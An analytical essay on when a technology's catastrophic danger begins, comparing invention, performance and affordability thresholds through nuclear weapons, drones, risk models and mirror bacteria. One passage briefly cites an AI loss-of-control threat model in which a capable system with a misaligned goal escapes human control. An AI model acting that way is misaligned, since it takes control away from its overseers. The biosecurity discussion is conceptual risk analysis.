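# Does a technology's catastrophic risk begin when it is invented, or when it becomes good enough or cheap enough?

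## Three dates at which a technology can become dangerous

Technologies that could cause a catastrophe differ in when the danger begins. An organism that spreads by itself and kills most of the people it infects is dangerous as soon as one laboratory has made it, whatever the work cost, because it then copies itself. Some biologists fear this of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. An armed, pilotless drone, by contrast, can kill only a few people. A group that wants to destroy a city needs thousands of drones, so the danger to the city depends on what thousands cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow if AI sped up research and industry, includes among its examples of threats both a one-off release of a new bioweapon, which could kill most people on Earth unless they had prepared very thoroughly,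 and "vast drone armies".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), drew a similar contrast while holding the effort equal. He imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they can make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, though a well-funded terrorist group would become a much greater threat. If they can make a biological agent that kills billions in a single release, he expects civilization to end within a few years, since only one group has to succeed. When the danger begins therefore depends on the harm from each use as well as on how hard the technology is to make.

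### The dates, and what else has to be in place

The *first working example* of a technology is the first instance that does what it is meant to do, regardless of its price or who has it. The *invention date* is the date on which that example first exists, even if nobody announces, sells or releases it. The *performance threshold* is the level of ability, including reliability, at which the technology makes a given harm possible in a given context. *Context* means everything besides the technology that determines whether harm follows, namely the users' skills, materials and motives, and the defences they meet. The *affordability threshold* is the price at which a given group of actors can afford that performance. The three dates are the invention date and the dates on which the technology crosses each of the two thresholds.

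These dates can be years apart. In a hypothetical example, a company flies the first pilotless attack drone in year 0, and it finds its target one time in five. An attack on a city in this example takes 1,000 drones that find their targets nine times in ten. Engineers reach that accuracy in year 6, and the price then halves every year.

| Year | Finds its target | Price of one | Price of 1,000 | Who could mount the attack |
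|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 5 | $100 million | $100 billion | nobody |
| 6 | 9 times in 10 | $2 million | $2 billion | a large state |
| 11 | 9 times in 10 | $62,500 | $62.5 million | a small state |
| 16 | 9 times in 10 | about $2,000 | about $2 million | a well-funded terrorist group |

The drone is invented in year 0 and crosses the performance threshold in year 6. The date it crosses the affordability threshold depends on the buyer. The large state can pay at once, but the terrorist group has to wait another ten years.

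Now suppose the city installs a defence that stops nine drones in ten. Although the drone itself has not changed, the attackers need 10,000 instead of 1,000, so the group with $2 million must wait for the price to fall another tenfold, which takes a little over three years at this rate.

For a self-spreading organism, the three dates coincide. A microbe that can't spread is not yet a working example, and whoever made the first one that can has already paid for it. But the danger also depends on context. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures. He at first thought their existence followed from the laws of physics and the current state of technology. He later found this too simple, because whether a given molecule sets off a pandemic also depends on how well existing immune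 systems can make antibodies against it.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Nobody seems to have set out these three dates together under an established name. The ideas behind them come from the philosophy of technology, nuclear history and the economics of growth, and they don't fit together perfectly.

The best-known piece is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world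 leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. These features are context in the sense above, on the scale of a civilization, so the hypothesis is about a technology and its context together. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

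His main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that a bomb required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would find the same trick. Confiscating the glass and the batteries would take years, and cities would burn in the meantime. One such bomb could not devastate civilization, but if almost anyone could make one, hundreds of people probably would, and each might destroy a city. So a technology can be a black ball if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy.

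In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg calls it luck that nuclear weapons need rare substances, which are very expensive to refine and require plants that suit no other purpose. He sees no reason why someone who didn't yet know the physics would have ruled out starting a chain reaction with some clever arrangement of household ingredients. Such a bomb could have been invented on the same date as the real one and been just as powerful, but nearly everyone could have afforded it as soon as the method became known.

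The actual history of nuclear weapons is a good example of these dates differing. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. Yet when Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was believed to have ever had one.

The price of the weapons themselves did fall. Nielsen cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for an American B83 thermonuclear bomb, and converts it to about $8,000 per kilotonne of yield in 2023 dollars. The same energy bought as electricity would cost around $50,000. But $4.9 million was the cost to a country that already had the industry for making fissile material, and a newcomer would have to build that industry first. The cost of fissile material is therefore a better guide to how far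 the bomb will spread than the price of a warhead. This is why Bostrom advises against research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could allow smaller plants that use less power and so make it easier for newcomers to build a weapon that has existed since 1945.

The urn metaphor fits such cases poorly, because a ball is either black or not when somebody draws it. Bostrom qualifies the metaphor later in the paper, writing that a black-ball technology might at first need specialised equipment and that several years might pass before an average person could master it. The date when an average person can master it is in effect a second one, which the metaphor leaves out.

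### Will every possible technology arrive?

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, put forward in *The Future of Humanity* and elsewhere, is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Sandberg concedes that this can't be strictly true, because resources and time are finite and there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting because he thinks the important question is whether an advanced civilization could achieve any significant capability once somebody in it wanted to.

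A technology may be built long after someone conceives of it. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but it took until 1991 for engineers to build most of it, although Sandberg notes that the machining of Babbage's day was probably good enough.

Someone who accepts the conjecture can hope to delay an invention but not to prevent it. What the conjecture implies about price is less clear, because a cheap way to make a bomb is a separate capability from the bomb itself, and physics may or may not allow it. Sandberg expects that if the conjecture is even roughly true, somebody will eventually develop "lightweight" deadly technologies despite any bans.

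### Risks of passing through and risks of staying

Whether postponement helps also depends on whether the risk is a transition risk or a state risk. A transition risk, also called a step risk, is incurred once, in moving to a new technological state. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given state. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of state risk: if we can't deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029.

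The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work this out with a hazard rate, written δ, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

so what counts is the total area under the hazard curve. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent over one century and 18 per cent over two. A one-off transition risk of 10 per cent stays at 10 per cent whether the world takes it now or a hundred years later, unless somebody uses the hundred years to make the transition safer.

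Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from this that if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, a world that moves twice as fast through a dangerous range of levels takes on half the risk there. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because any constant hazard rate above zero eventually brings catastrophe. They acknowledge that the argument requires everything to speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while only the dangerous technology accelerates, and the probability of long-run survival drops to zero. Speed doesn't reduce transition risk in the simplest model, a game of Russian roulette in which each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster. Running the experiments earlier doesn't change the total risk, but never running them lowers it.

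A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* had the opposite intuition, that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard rate would fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Whether it would depends on whether something dangerous already exists. The claim in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that development can lower risk requires that something dangerous does, and nuclear arsenals seem enough to meet that condition.

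Nuclear weapons have carried both kinds of risk. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the Trinity test confirmed this in 1945, so the world faced that risk only once. The physicists' calculations were not always so accurate. In 1954 they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing to the Castle Bravo explosion, so they expected a yield of 6 megatons when the actual yield was 15. The arsenals that followed, which Bostrom puts at 70,000 warheads in 1986, are a state risk, which the world faces every year.

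Writers on AI are similarly divided. The EA Forum page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead describes a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a future AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of human control if a misaligned goal or a malfunction triggers one. On this account, exposure to the risk starts when the system reaches that capability and lasts as long as the system is in service.

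### What to watch, how much warning, and which lever

For the self-spreading organism, the useful measure is progress towards the first working example, and a price index would not help. For the drones, it is the price of a thousand that meet the required standard, and news of a prototype matters much less. For a technology that does not yet perform well enough, it is test results.

The dates also differ in how much warning they give. Expert opinion can be a very poor guide shortly before an invention. Szilard had his idea on a walk, annoyed by a newspaper report that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, insisted during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. A falling price is easier to see coming. In the drone example, the city has ten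 years between the first capable drone and the first terrorist group that can afford a fleet. But somebody may discover a cheap method overnight, as in the easy bomb example.

Restricting access works when the technology depends on something scarce. Sandberg looked at bans on technologies from margarine to blinding lasers and found that they can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when small, cheap, hidden workshops can make the technology. None of the bans prevented every violation, which matters little for drones but a great deal for an organism that needs to escape only once to cause a catastrophe. For such an organism, it is better to delay making it, or never make it. Delay helps only if people use the time, for instance to get protective technologies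 ready first, which is the idea behind differential technology development.

Partial limits on access may also reduce risk less than they seem to. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would willingly cause mass destruction might cut the risk from a technology open to everyone by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or a hundred thousand, and halving their number is a small change compared with that range. The same reasoning seems to apply to the number of people who can afford the technology, so keeping out half of them would do little, though confining the technology to a dozen laboratories could reduce the risk a lot.

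## How to classify a technology

Four questions help to tell whether a technology's danger begins with its invention or later:

1. Could one example, in the best-resourced hands, cause the catastrophe?
2. Does the harm need a rare malicious or careless user, so that the number of users matters?
3. Is it price, skill or performance that now holds users back?
4. Do defences improve as the technology spreads?

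It makes sense to consider first whether a single example of the technology could cause a catastrophe. The first builder tends to have plenty of money and decent safety measures, so if the technology could cause a catastrophe even in their hands, keeping it from everyone else doesn't remove the danger. This is true of a lethal self-spreading organism but not of a single drone.

If one example isn't enough, the next question is how common dangerous users are. Suppose one user in a million would use a technology to cause a catastrophe. Ten users would almost certainly be harmless, but ten million would probably include about ten dangerous people. A fall in price that takes the technology from ten users to ten million therefore creates the danger, even if the technology stays the same.

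Which development would let more people use a technology depends on what stops them now. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research. For nuclear terrorism, the main obstacle was access to materials. Clancy thinks advances in AI could make the research dramatically easier. They would help much less if someone had the skill but no uranium. Where there are two obstacles, removing only one may change very little.

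Defences matter because a technology that spreads also reaches defenders, who can study it and have more reason to pay for protection. This can make each user less dangerous as the number of users grows, but it doesn't always happen, and defences have to be in use outside the laboratory to protect anyone.

*Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a similar framework, which the US Department of Defense and other agencies requested from the National Academies in 2016 to find out which advances in synthetic biology created new vulnerabilities. One of its four factors is how usable a technology is. The framework is also meant to identify bottlenecks and barriers and to monitor the advances that remove them.

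### Putting the answers into a formula

The formula below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from no published source. If t is the number of years since the invention date, the total risk of catastrophe by then is

R(t) = 1 − (1 − q)·exp(−∫₀ᵗ N·p ds)

Here q is the one-off chance that the first working example causes the catastrophe. N is the number of actors who can obtain the required performance, and p is each actor's yearly chance of causing the catastrophe. Both N and p can change over time. The factor (1 − q) is the chance of surviving the invention, and the exponential is the chance of surviving the years since, with N·p as the hazard rate.

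Suppose q is 2 per cent, and 100 actors each have a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, so that N·p is 1 per cent a year. After five years the exponential is about 0.951. Multiplying by 0.98 gives a 93.2 per cent chance of survival, so the total risk is 6.8 per cent. With ten times as many actors, the total risk is about 41 per cent.

| Case | q | N·p per year | Risk after five years |
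|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actors | 2% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 100 actors, safer first example | 1% | 1% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 actors | 2% | 10% | 41% |
| 1,000 actors, safer first example | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 actors, defences that halve p | 2% | 5% | 24% |

Halving the risk from the first example lowers the total by about one percentage point in either case, which is a fair share of 6.8% but very little of 41%. If the defences had cut p to a tenth of its original value, the 1,000 actors would together pose no more risk than the original 100.

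Delay affects the two terms differently. Postponing the invention by five years moves both back equally, but q stays at 2 per cent unless somebody uses the time to reduce it, for example by building better containment or stockpiling a treatment.

Postponing the spread reduces the risk even if nobody makes good use of the extra time, because it keeps the number of actors, N, down for as long as it lasts. If the number rises from 100 to 1,000 at the end of year two, the cumulative risk by the end of year five is about 29 per cent. If export controls hold it at 100 until the end of year four, that risk falls to about 15 per cent, although the yearly risk from then on is still 10 per cent.

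People have long disagreed about how much time a delay could gain. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. He concluded that people would have to muddle through. Clancy replies that several years might now matter a lot, since AI could soon produce defences that don't exist today. He worries that a philanthropist who speeds up science in general could let terrorists get their tools before those defences are ready.

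Clancy's own model has a "time of perils", which begins with a sudden jump in the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe once science reaches a certain point. To estimate the size of the jump, he uses a forecasting tournament in which 170 people spent months on questions about existential risk. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions. The median specialist gave an 8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, and a 10.25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 1.5 and 4 per cent.

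A rough calculation from the specialists' medians gives a hazard of about 0.35 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, and only 0.05 per cent a year for the rest of the century. They seem to expect the danger to come and then mostly pass, as would happen if defences caught up. The superforecasters' figures imply about 0.06 per cent a year before 2050 and 0.05 per cent after. For human extinction, Clancy estimates that the specialists' yearly risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. Anyone who uses the formula for biology therefore has to choose between estimates of N·p that differ by a factor of several, or of more than a hundred for extinction.

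### How long a world with many dangerous actors lasts

The N·p term on its own is close to a model that Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, developed to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. He assumes that E actors can each end civilization and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. They act independently, and the first to act always succeeds. The chance of lasting y years is then

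C(y) = (1 − P)^(E·y)

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives a median survival time of about ln 2 / (E·P), or 0.7 / (E·P). This model has no one-off risk at invention.

Sotos puts E at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two actors, a median of about 1,000 years requires P to be at most 0.00035, or roughly one in 2,900 a year. If 10,000 people had the same power, each would have to be about 5,000 times less likely to use it to keep the same median.

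The count is as low as two because E includes only actors with the "full stack", who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but this adds almost nobody to E. A good defence also lowers E. In the terms of the earlier formula, E is the number of people who have crossed both the performance and the affordability threshold in their actual context.

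For biology, Sotos can offer only a rough ceiling on E. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques, and nearly 180,000 of them published five or more. Sotos concedes that far fewer were engineering organisms. In a later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he calculates that if each of the 180,000 had a one in a million chance per year of causing a civilization-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. A world with that hazard would have had only about a one in seven chance of surviving from the end of 2015 to the autumn of 2026. Our survival suggests that the product of E and P is much lower, but this is weak evidence because people can only observe survival in a world that survived.

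Assuming a fixed E also makes the outlook seem better than it is if the technology is spreading. Sotos shows that if E grows at a rate r, a median of M years shrinks to ln(1 + r·M)/r. With growth of only 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

The median time to catastrophe is probably the wrong figure to plan around, since few people would accept an even chance of catastrophe. The risk reaches 1 per cent in about one seventieth of that time. With 10,000 actors who each have a one in ten million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, that takes ten years. Sotos suggests comparing the time to 1 per cent with the time needed to develop a defence, which seems a sensible use of the model even for someone who doubts his inputs.

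The assumption that all the actors are identical is less limiting than it might seem. Sotos shows that as long as no actor's yearly probability exceeds about 0.1, only the sum of the probabilities matters, so an actor three times as dangerous as the others counts as three actors.

But one actor can make up most of that sum, so the number of users is a good guide only when no single user dominates. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least $1 billion, which Sotos considers as one possible price of a civilization-ending microbe. If each had a one in a million chance a year of ending civilization, the median time until that happened would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance a year, the median would be 4.2 years. The other 2,754 would then account for less than 2 per cent of the hazard, so taking the technology away from all of them would hardly help.

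The assumption of independence is harder to defend. It is doubtful even for the two leaders, because a false alarm or a crisis would make both more likely to launch in the same week. When actors tend to move together, the chance that at least one of them acts in a given year is lower than the model implies. A thousand independent actors, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, would produce at least one in 63 per cent of years. If they all acted in the same years or not at all, the figure would be 0.1 per cent. Influence between actors can also raise the danger, as when a failed attack inspires imitators. A failed attack may instead frighten governments into building defences, but Sotos leaves such near misses out of the model.

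He also claims that allowing P to vary around its average can only shorten the survival time, so his figures are a best case. This is true of known differences between actors, but not if all the actors share one probability and nobody knows what it is. Suppose the total hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent a year, averaging 1 per cent. The chance of lasting a century is then about 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the hazard were known to be 1 per cent. Because Clancy's forecasters disagree, this kind of uncertainty is probably more important in practice.

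### Which actors are likely to succeed

In Sotos's model, an actor either can end civilization or can't. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) lets ability vary, to compare the biological risk from the many people with few resources with the risk from the few who have a lot. In its risk chain, an actor must complete every step between intent and a biological event. The chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, steepens and then levels off. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones.

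When a catastrophe that requires many steps occurs, the model in *Who Should We Fear More* implies that a powerful actor probably caused it, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of required steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely cause.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10 powerful actors each have a 90% chance of passing each step, and 100,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance. If there are ten steps, a success is about six times as likely to come from the powerful group, but if there are five, it is about 40 times as likely to come from the weak group. A tool that halves the number of steps therefore helps the weak actors much more, because they were failing at most of the steps, while the powerful actors hardly need it. This means N can rise very suddenly even when progress looks gradual.

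All of this assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for a new organism one step, finding out whether it would spread outside the laboratory, is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than all the others. He says spread depends mostly on the environment, so nobody can predict it from the organism's design alone. He concludes that only a well-resourced group that intended harm could create such a threat. He wants governments to put less effort into controlling widespread access and more into intelligence work, since a programme of that size would be visible.

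If one of the five steps in the example above now stops all but one in 100,000 of the weak actors, while the powerful still pass it half the time, the powerful group becomes about 400 times as likely to be the source. So Montague's conclusion follows if his premise is right. But the premise is less secure, because he acknowledges that empirical data are lacking, and his multiplier comes from reasoning about ecosystems, not measurement. He also says Sandberg and Nelson found that the numerous weak actors pose most of the danger, but this is true in their model only when the chain is short.

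If Montague is right, cheaper equipment matters much less for new organisms than many people fear, and progress by a few large programmes matters more. This would reverse as soon as an advance made his hard step easy.

### When the danger comes from growth itself

The models so far take the technology as given and vary who has it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead consider the technology of a whole civilization, and let the hazard depend either on its level or on how fast the level rises. When it depends on the level, they write the hazard rate as

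δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where A is the level of technology. The variable x is the share of its possible consumption that society actually enjoys, so a lower x means larger sacrifices for safety. The constants α and β set how strongly each affects the hazard, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. For risks that come from developing new technology they add the speed of progress, written Ȧ:

δ = δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^ζ·x^β

The exponent ζ determines whether going faster is safer. A civilization that moves at speed Ȧ spends time 1/Ȧ at each level. Its risk at that level is the hazard rate multiplied by this time, so if x stays fixed, the risk is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed therefore halves the risk if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1 and doubles it if ζ is 2. When ζ is 0, the hazard rate depends on the level but not the speed, which corresponds to the N·p term for a single technology. When ζ is 1, the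 civilization is playing Russian roulette, which corresponds to q. A value above 1 would mean that developments are more dangerous when they happen together, perhaps because regulators can't keep up with them.

One way to classify a risk is to ask whether the hazard would continue if everybody stopped developing the technology tomorrow. If it would, it is a state risk. A risk expressed per year isn't necessarily a state risk. Clancy describes an illustration by the economist Chad Jones in which AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Depending on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich, the best choice is either to run the AI for 40 years, with a one in three risk of death, or to stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Jones's model as essentially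 equivalent to Russian roulette, because the hazard accompanies growth and ends when growth stops. Real AI systems might not fit the model, since those already in service could keep running after development stopped.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let society choose x. A poor society accepts new technology without restraint, but as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more. The hazard therefore rises and later falls. In one simulation, they set today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year and have it peak about 25 years from now. Civilization then has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If policy is this good, a brief acceleration can lower the risk even when ζ is well above 1. With the simulation's values, it does so for ζ below 5, provided that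 society has already begun making sacrifices for safety.

Policy may not be this good, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that it falls far short. The result also relies on safety measures that protect against several risks at once, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that it is often possible to speed up vaccines and hold back the tools for engineering pathogens, which may reduce the risk more than any change in the general pace. Comparing technologies in this way is more relevant to a decision about a single technology than comparing general rates of progress.

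### Is there really a moment of invention?

The formula puts q at a single date, and historians of technology have reason to object. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used designers' recollections to study how nuclear weapons developed and spread. They argue that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which exists in people and not in equations or diagrams. Quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which can be passed on in a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps could not be.

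The physicists of the Manhattan Project thought at first that the hard part of building an atomic bomb was producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs besides the will and the fissile material, including chemists, specialists in electronics, processing plants and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

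A group of people can also lose the knowledge it has to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them later would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy them. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the conditions for lasting disarmament.

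This changes how to apply the formula. Invention is better treated as a period than a date, with q as the chance of catastrophe during that period. N can also fall, because experts retire and factories close, so a state risk can shrink without any new defence. If newcomers have to reinvent the technology, some of them may run the one-off risk again.

Whether each new group that develops a technology adds to the risk depends on where the risk comes from. Teller's question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere had the same answer for every country, so the first test settled it. But each inexperienced team adds its own chance of an accident. If five groups each have to learn by trial and error, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way, the combined risk is 9.6 per cent. Sharing the first group's safety knowledge could lower this risk, but it might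 also help more groups to succeed.

The objection is strongest for things that people must rebuild each time, such as bombs, and weaker for anything that copies itself or that others can copy. Once somebody has released a self-spreading organism, it can keep spreading even if nobody remembers how to make it. Likewise, people can run a copy of a trained AI model without knowing how its developers trained it. For these technologies, the first working example still marks a fairly sharp change, however long it took to develop.

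Most technologies carry both a one-off risk at invention (q) and a risk that accumulates as they spread (N·p). Technologies that are dangerous only at invention, or only once they spread, are limiting cases in which N·p or q, respectively, is close to zero. A laboratory that makes a dangerous organism, for example, takes a one-off risk that the organism will escape. If it doesn't escape, the accumulating risk begins as other laboratories learn to make it. If the one-off risk is 2 per cent and the hazard is 1 per cent a year, the invention accounts for more of the total risk during the first two years, and the spread accounts for more after that.

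## When one example may be enough: mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are probably the best candidate for a technology whose danger comes almost entirely from its first working example. Nobody has made one or knows how dangerous one would be, but many of the scientists who have examined the risk think a single escape could do irreversible harm. Some had spent years working towards the technology before they warned against it, as two of them recount in Think Global Health.

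Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms that, like a pair of gloves, are mirror images and can't be turned to match each other. Chemists call this property chirality. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. The first would have to be made in a laboratory.

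Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. *Mirror of the unknown*, a 2025 comment in Nature, explains that left-handed glucose tastes as sweet as the ordinary kind but provides no calories because our enzymes can't break it down. For similar reasons, mirror-image molecules last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, which makes them attractive to drug developers. Unlike mirror bacteria, though, these drugs can't reproduce. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

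### Why a single release might be enough

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) make the main case against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a Science article by 38 researchers that summarises a 299-page technical report. They first consider whether such a bacterium could live outside a laboratory. It would struggle to use nutrients that have a handedness, but some nutrients have none. Adamala and colleagues think many natural environments, including animals' bodies, contain enough of these for common kinds of bacteria to grow.

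Once outside, the bacterium might have few enemies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not affect it.

It might also infect a very wide range of hosts. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium, or not at all. Most disease-causing microbes need special adaptations to the species they infect, but a mirror bacterium might not. If so, it could kill people, animals and plants, and infected animals would carry it to new places. People would then face a repeated risk of infection from their surroundings, even after an outbreak had ended.

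Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubt that countermeasures would be enough. Doctors could use mirror-image antibiotics and farmers could plant resistant crops, but these measures couldn't protect whole ecosystems. The technical report considers releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria, but finds "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms" (quoted by Micah Hanks in The Debrief).

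This argument doesn't depend on how much a mirror bacterium costs or how many people can make one. A laboratory could try to prevent an escape by making the bacterium depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues say that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories.

Mirror life's lack of interaction with ordinary life once looked like a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that wouldn't affect other organisms. Church has since co-written the warning with 37 others. His change of mind doesn't prove the warning right, but it makes the warning harder to dismiss as coming from people who never saw the appeal of mirror life.

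### How much of the case rests on experiment

Experiments support several steps of the argument, although none could use a living mirror cell. Researchers have found that the body has trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments it needs to start some immune responses, and that these proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. They have also shown that ordinary bacteria can grow well without any nutrients that have a handedness. It seems very safe to infer that a mirror version would grow equally well on the same food, because the chemistry is the same in reflection.

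Inferences about what would happen in a living animal or in soil are much less reliable. Michael Kay, one of the 38 authors, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there wasn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

There is some evidence that the immune system would resist mirror bacteria. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer capsules, which can provoke antibodies. A vaccine based on one of these capsules even helped immune cells engulf the bacterium it came from. But those antibodies arose without help from T cells, the white blood cells that normally strengthen such a response, and T cells probably couldn't respond to mirror proteins. The defence would therefore probably be weakened, and nobody knows whether it would keep an infected person alive.

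Evidence on medicines is at an even earlier stage. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that, in computer simulations, existing antibiotics attached less well to mirror versions of the molecules they target. The study did not test the antibiotics on bacteria.

The main scientific dispute is about fitness. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* claims that fully mirror microbes lack the metabolism to be a lasting threat. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at feeding, but think that having fewer predators might make up for it. The answer depends on whether the bacteria would divide faster than they died. In a hypothetical example, ordinary bacteria in some soil divide once a week on average and die at the same rate. A mirror strain that died a quarter as often would spread if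 it divided a third as often, but would die out if it divided a fifth as often. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium, and both would vary from place to place.

The question was still open when the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list unanswered questions including whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, how vulnerable they would be to predators and how quickly immune systems would respond. Some participants also warned that survivorship bias may lead biologists to overestimate a new organism's chances in the wild, because everything they know about living there comes from organisms that managed it.

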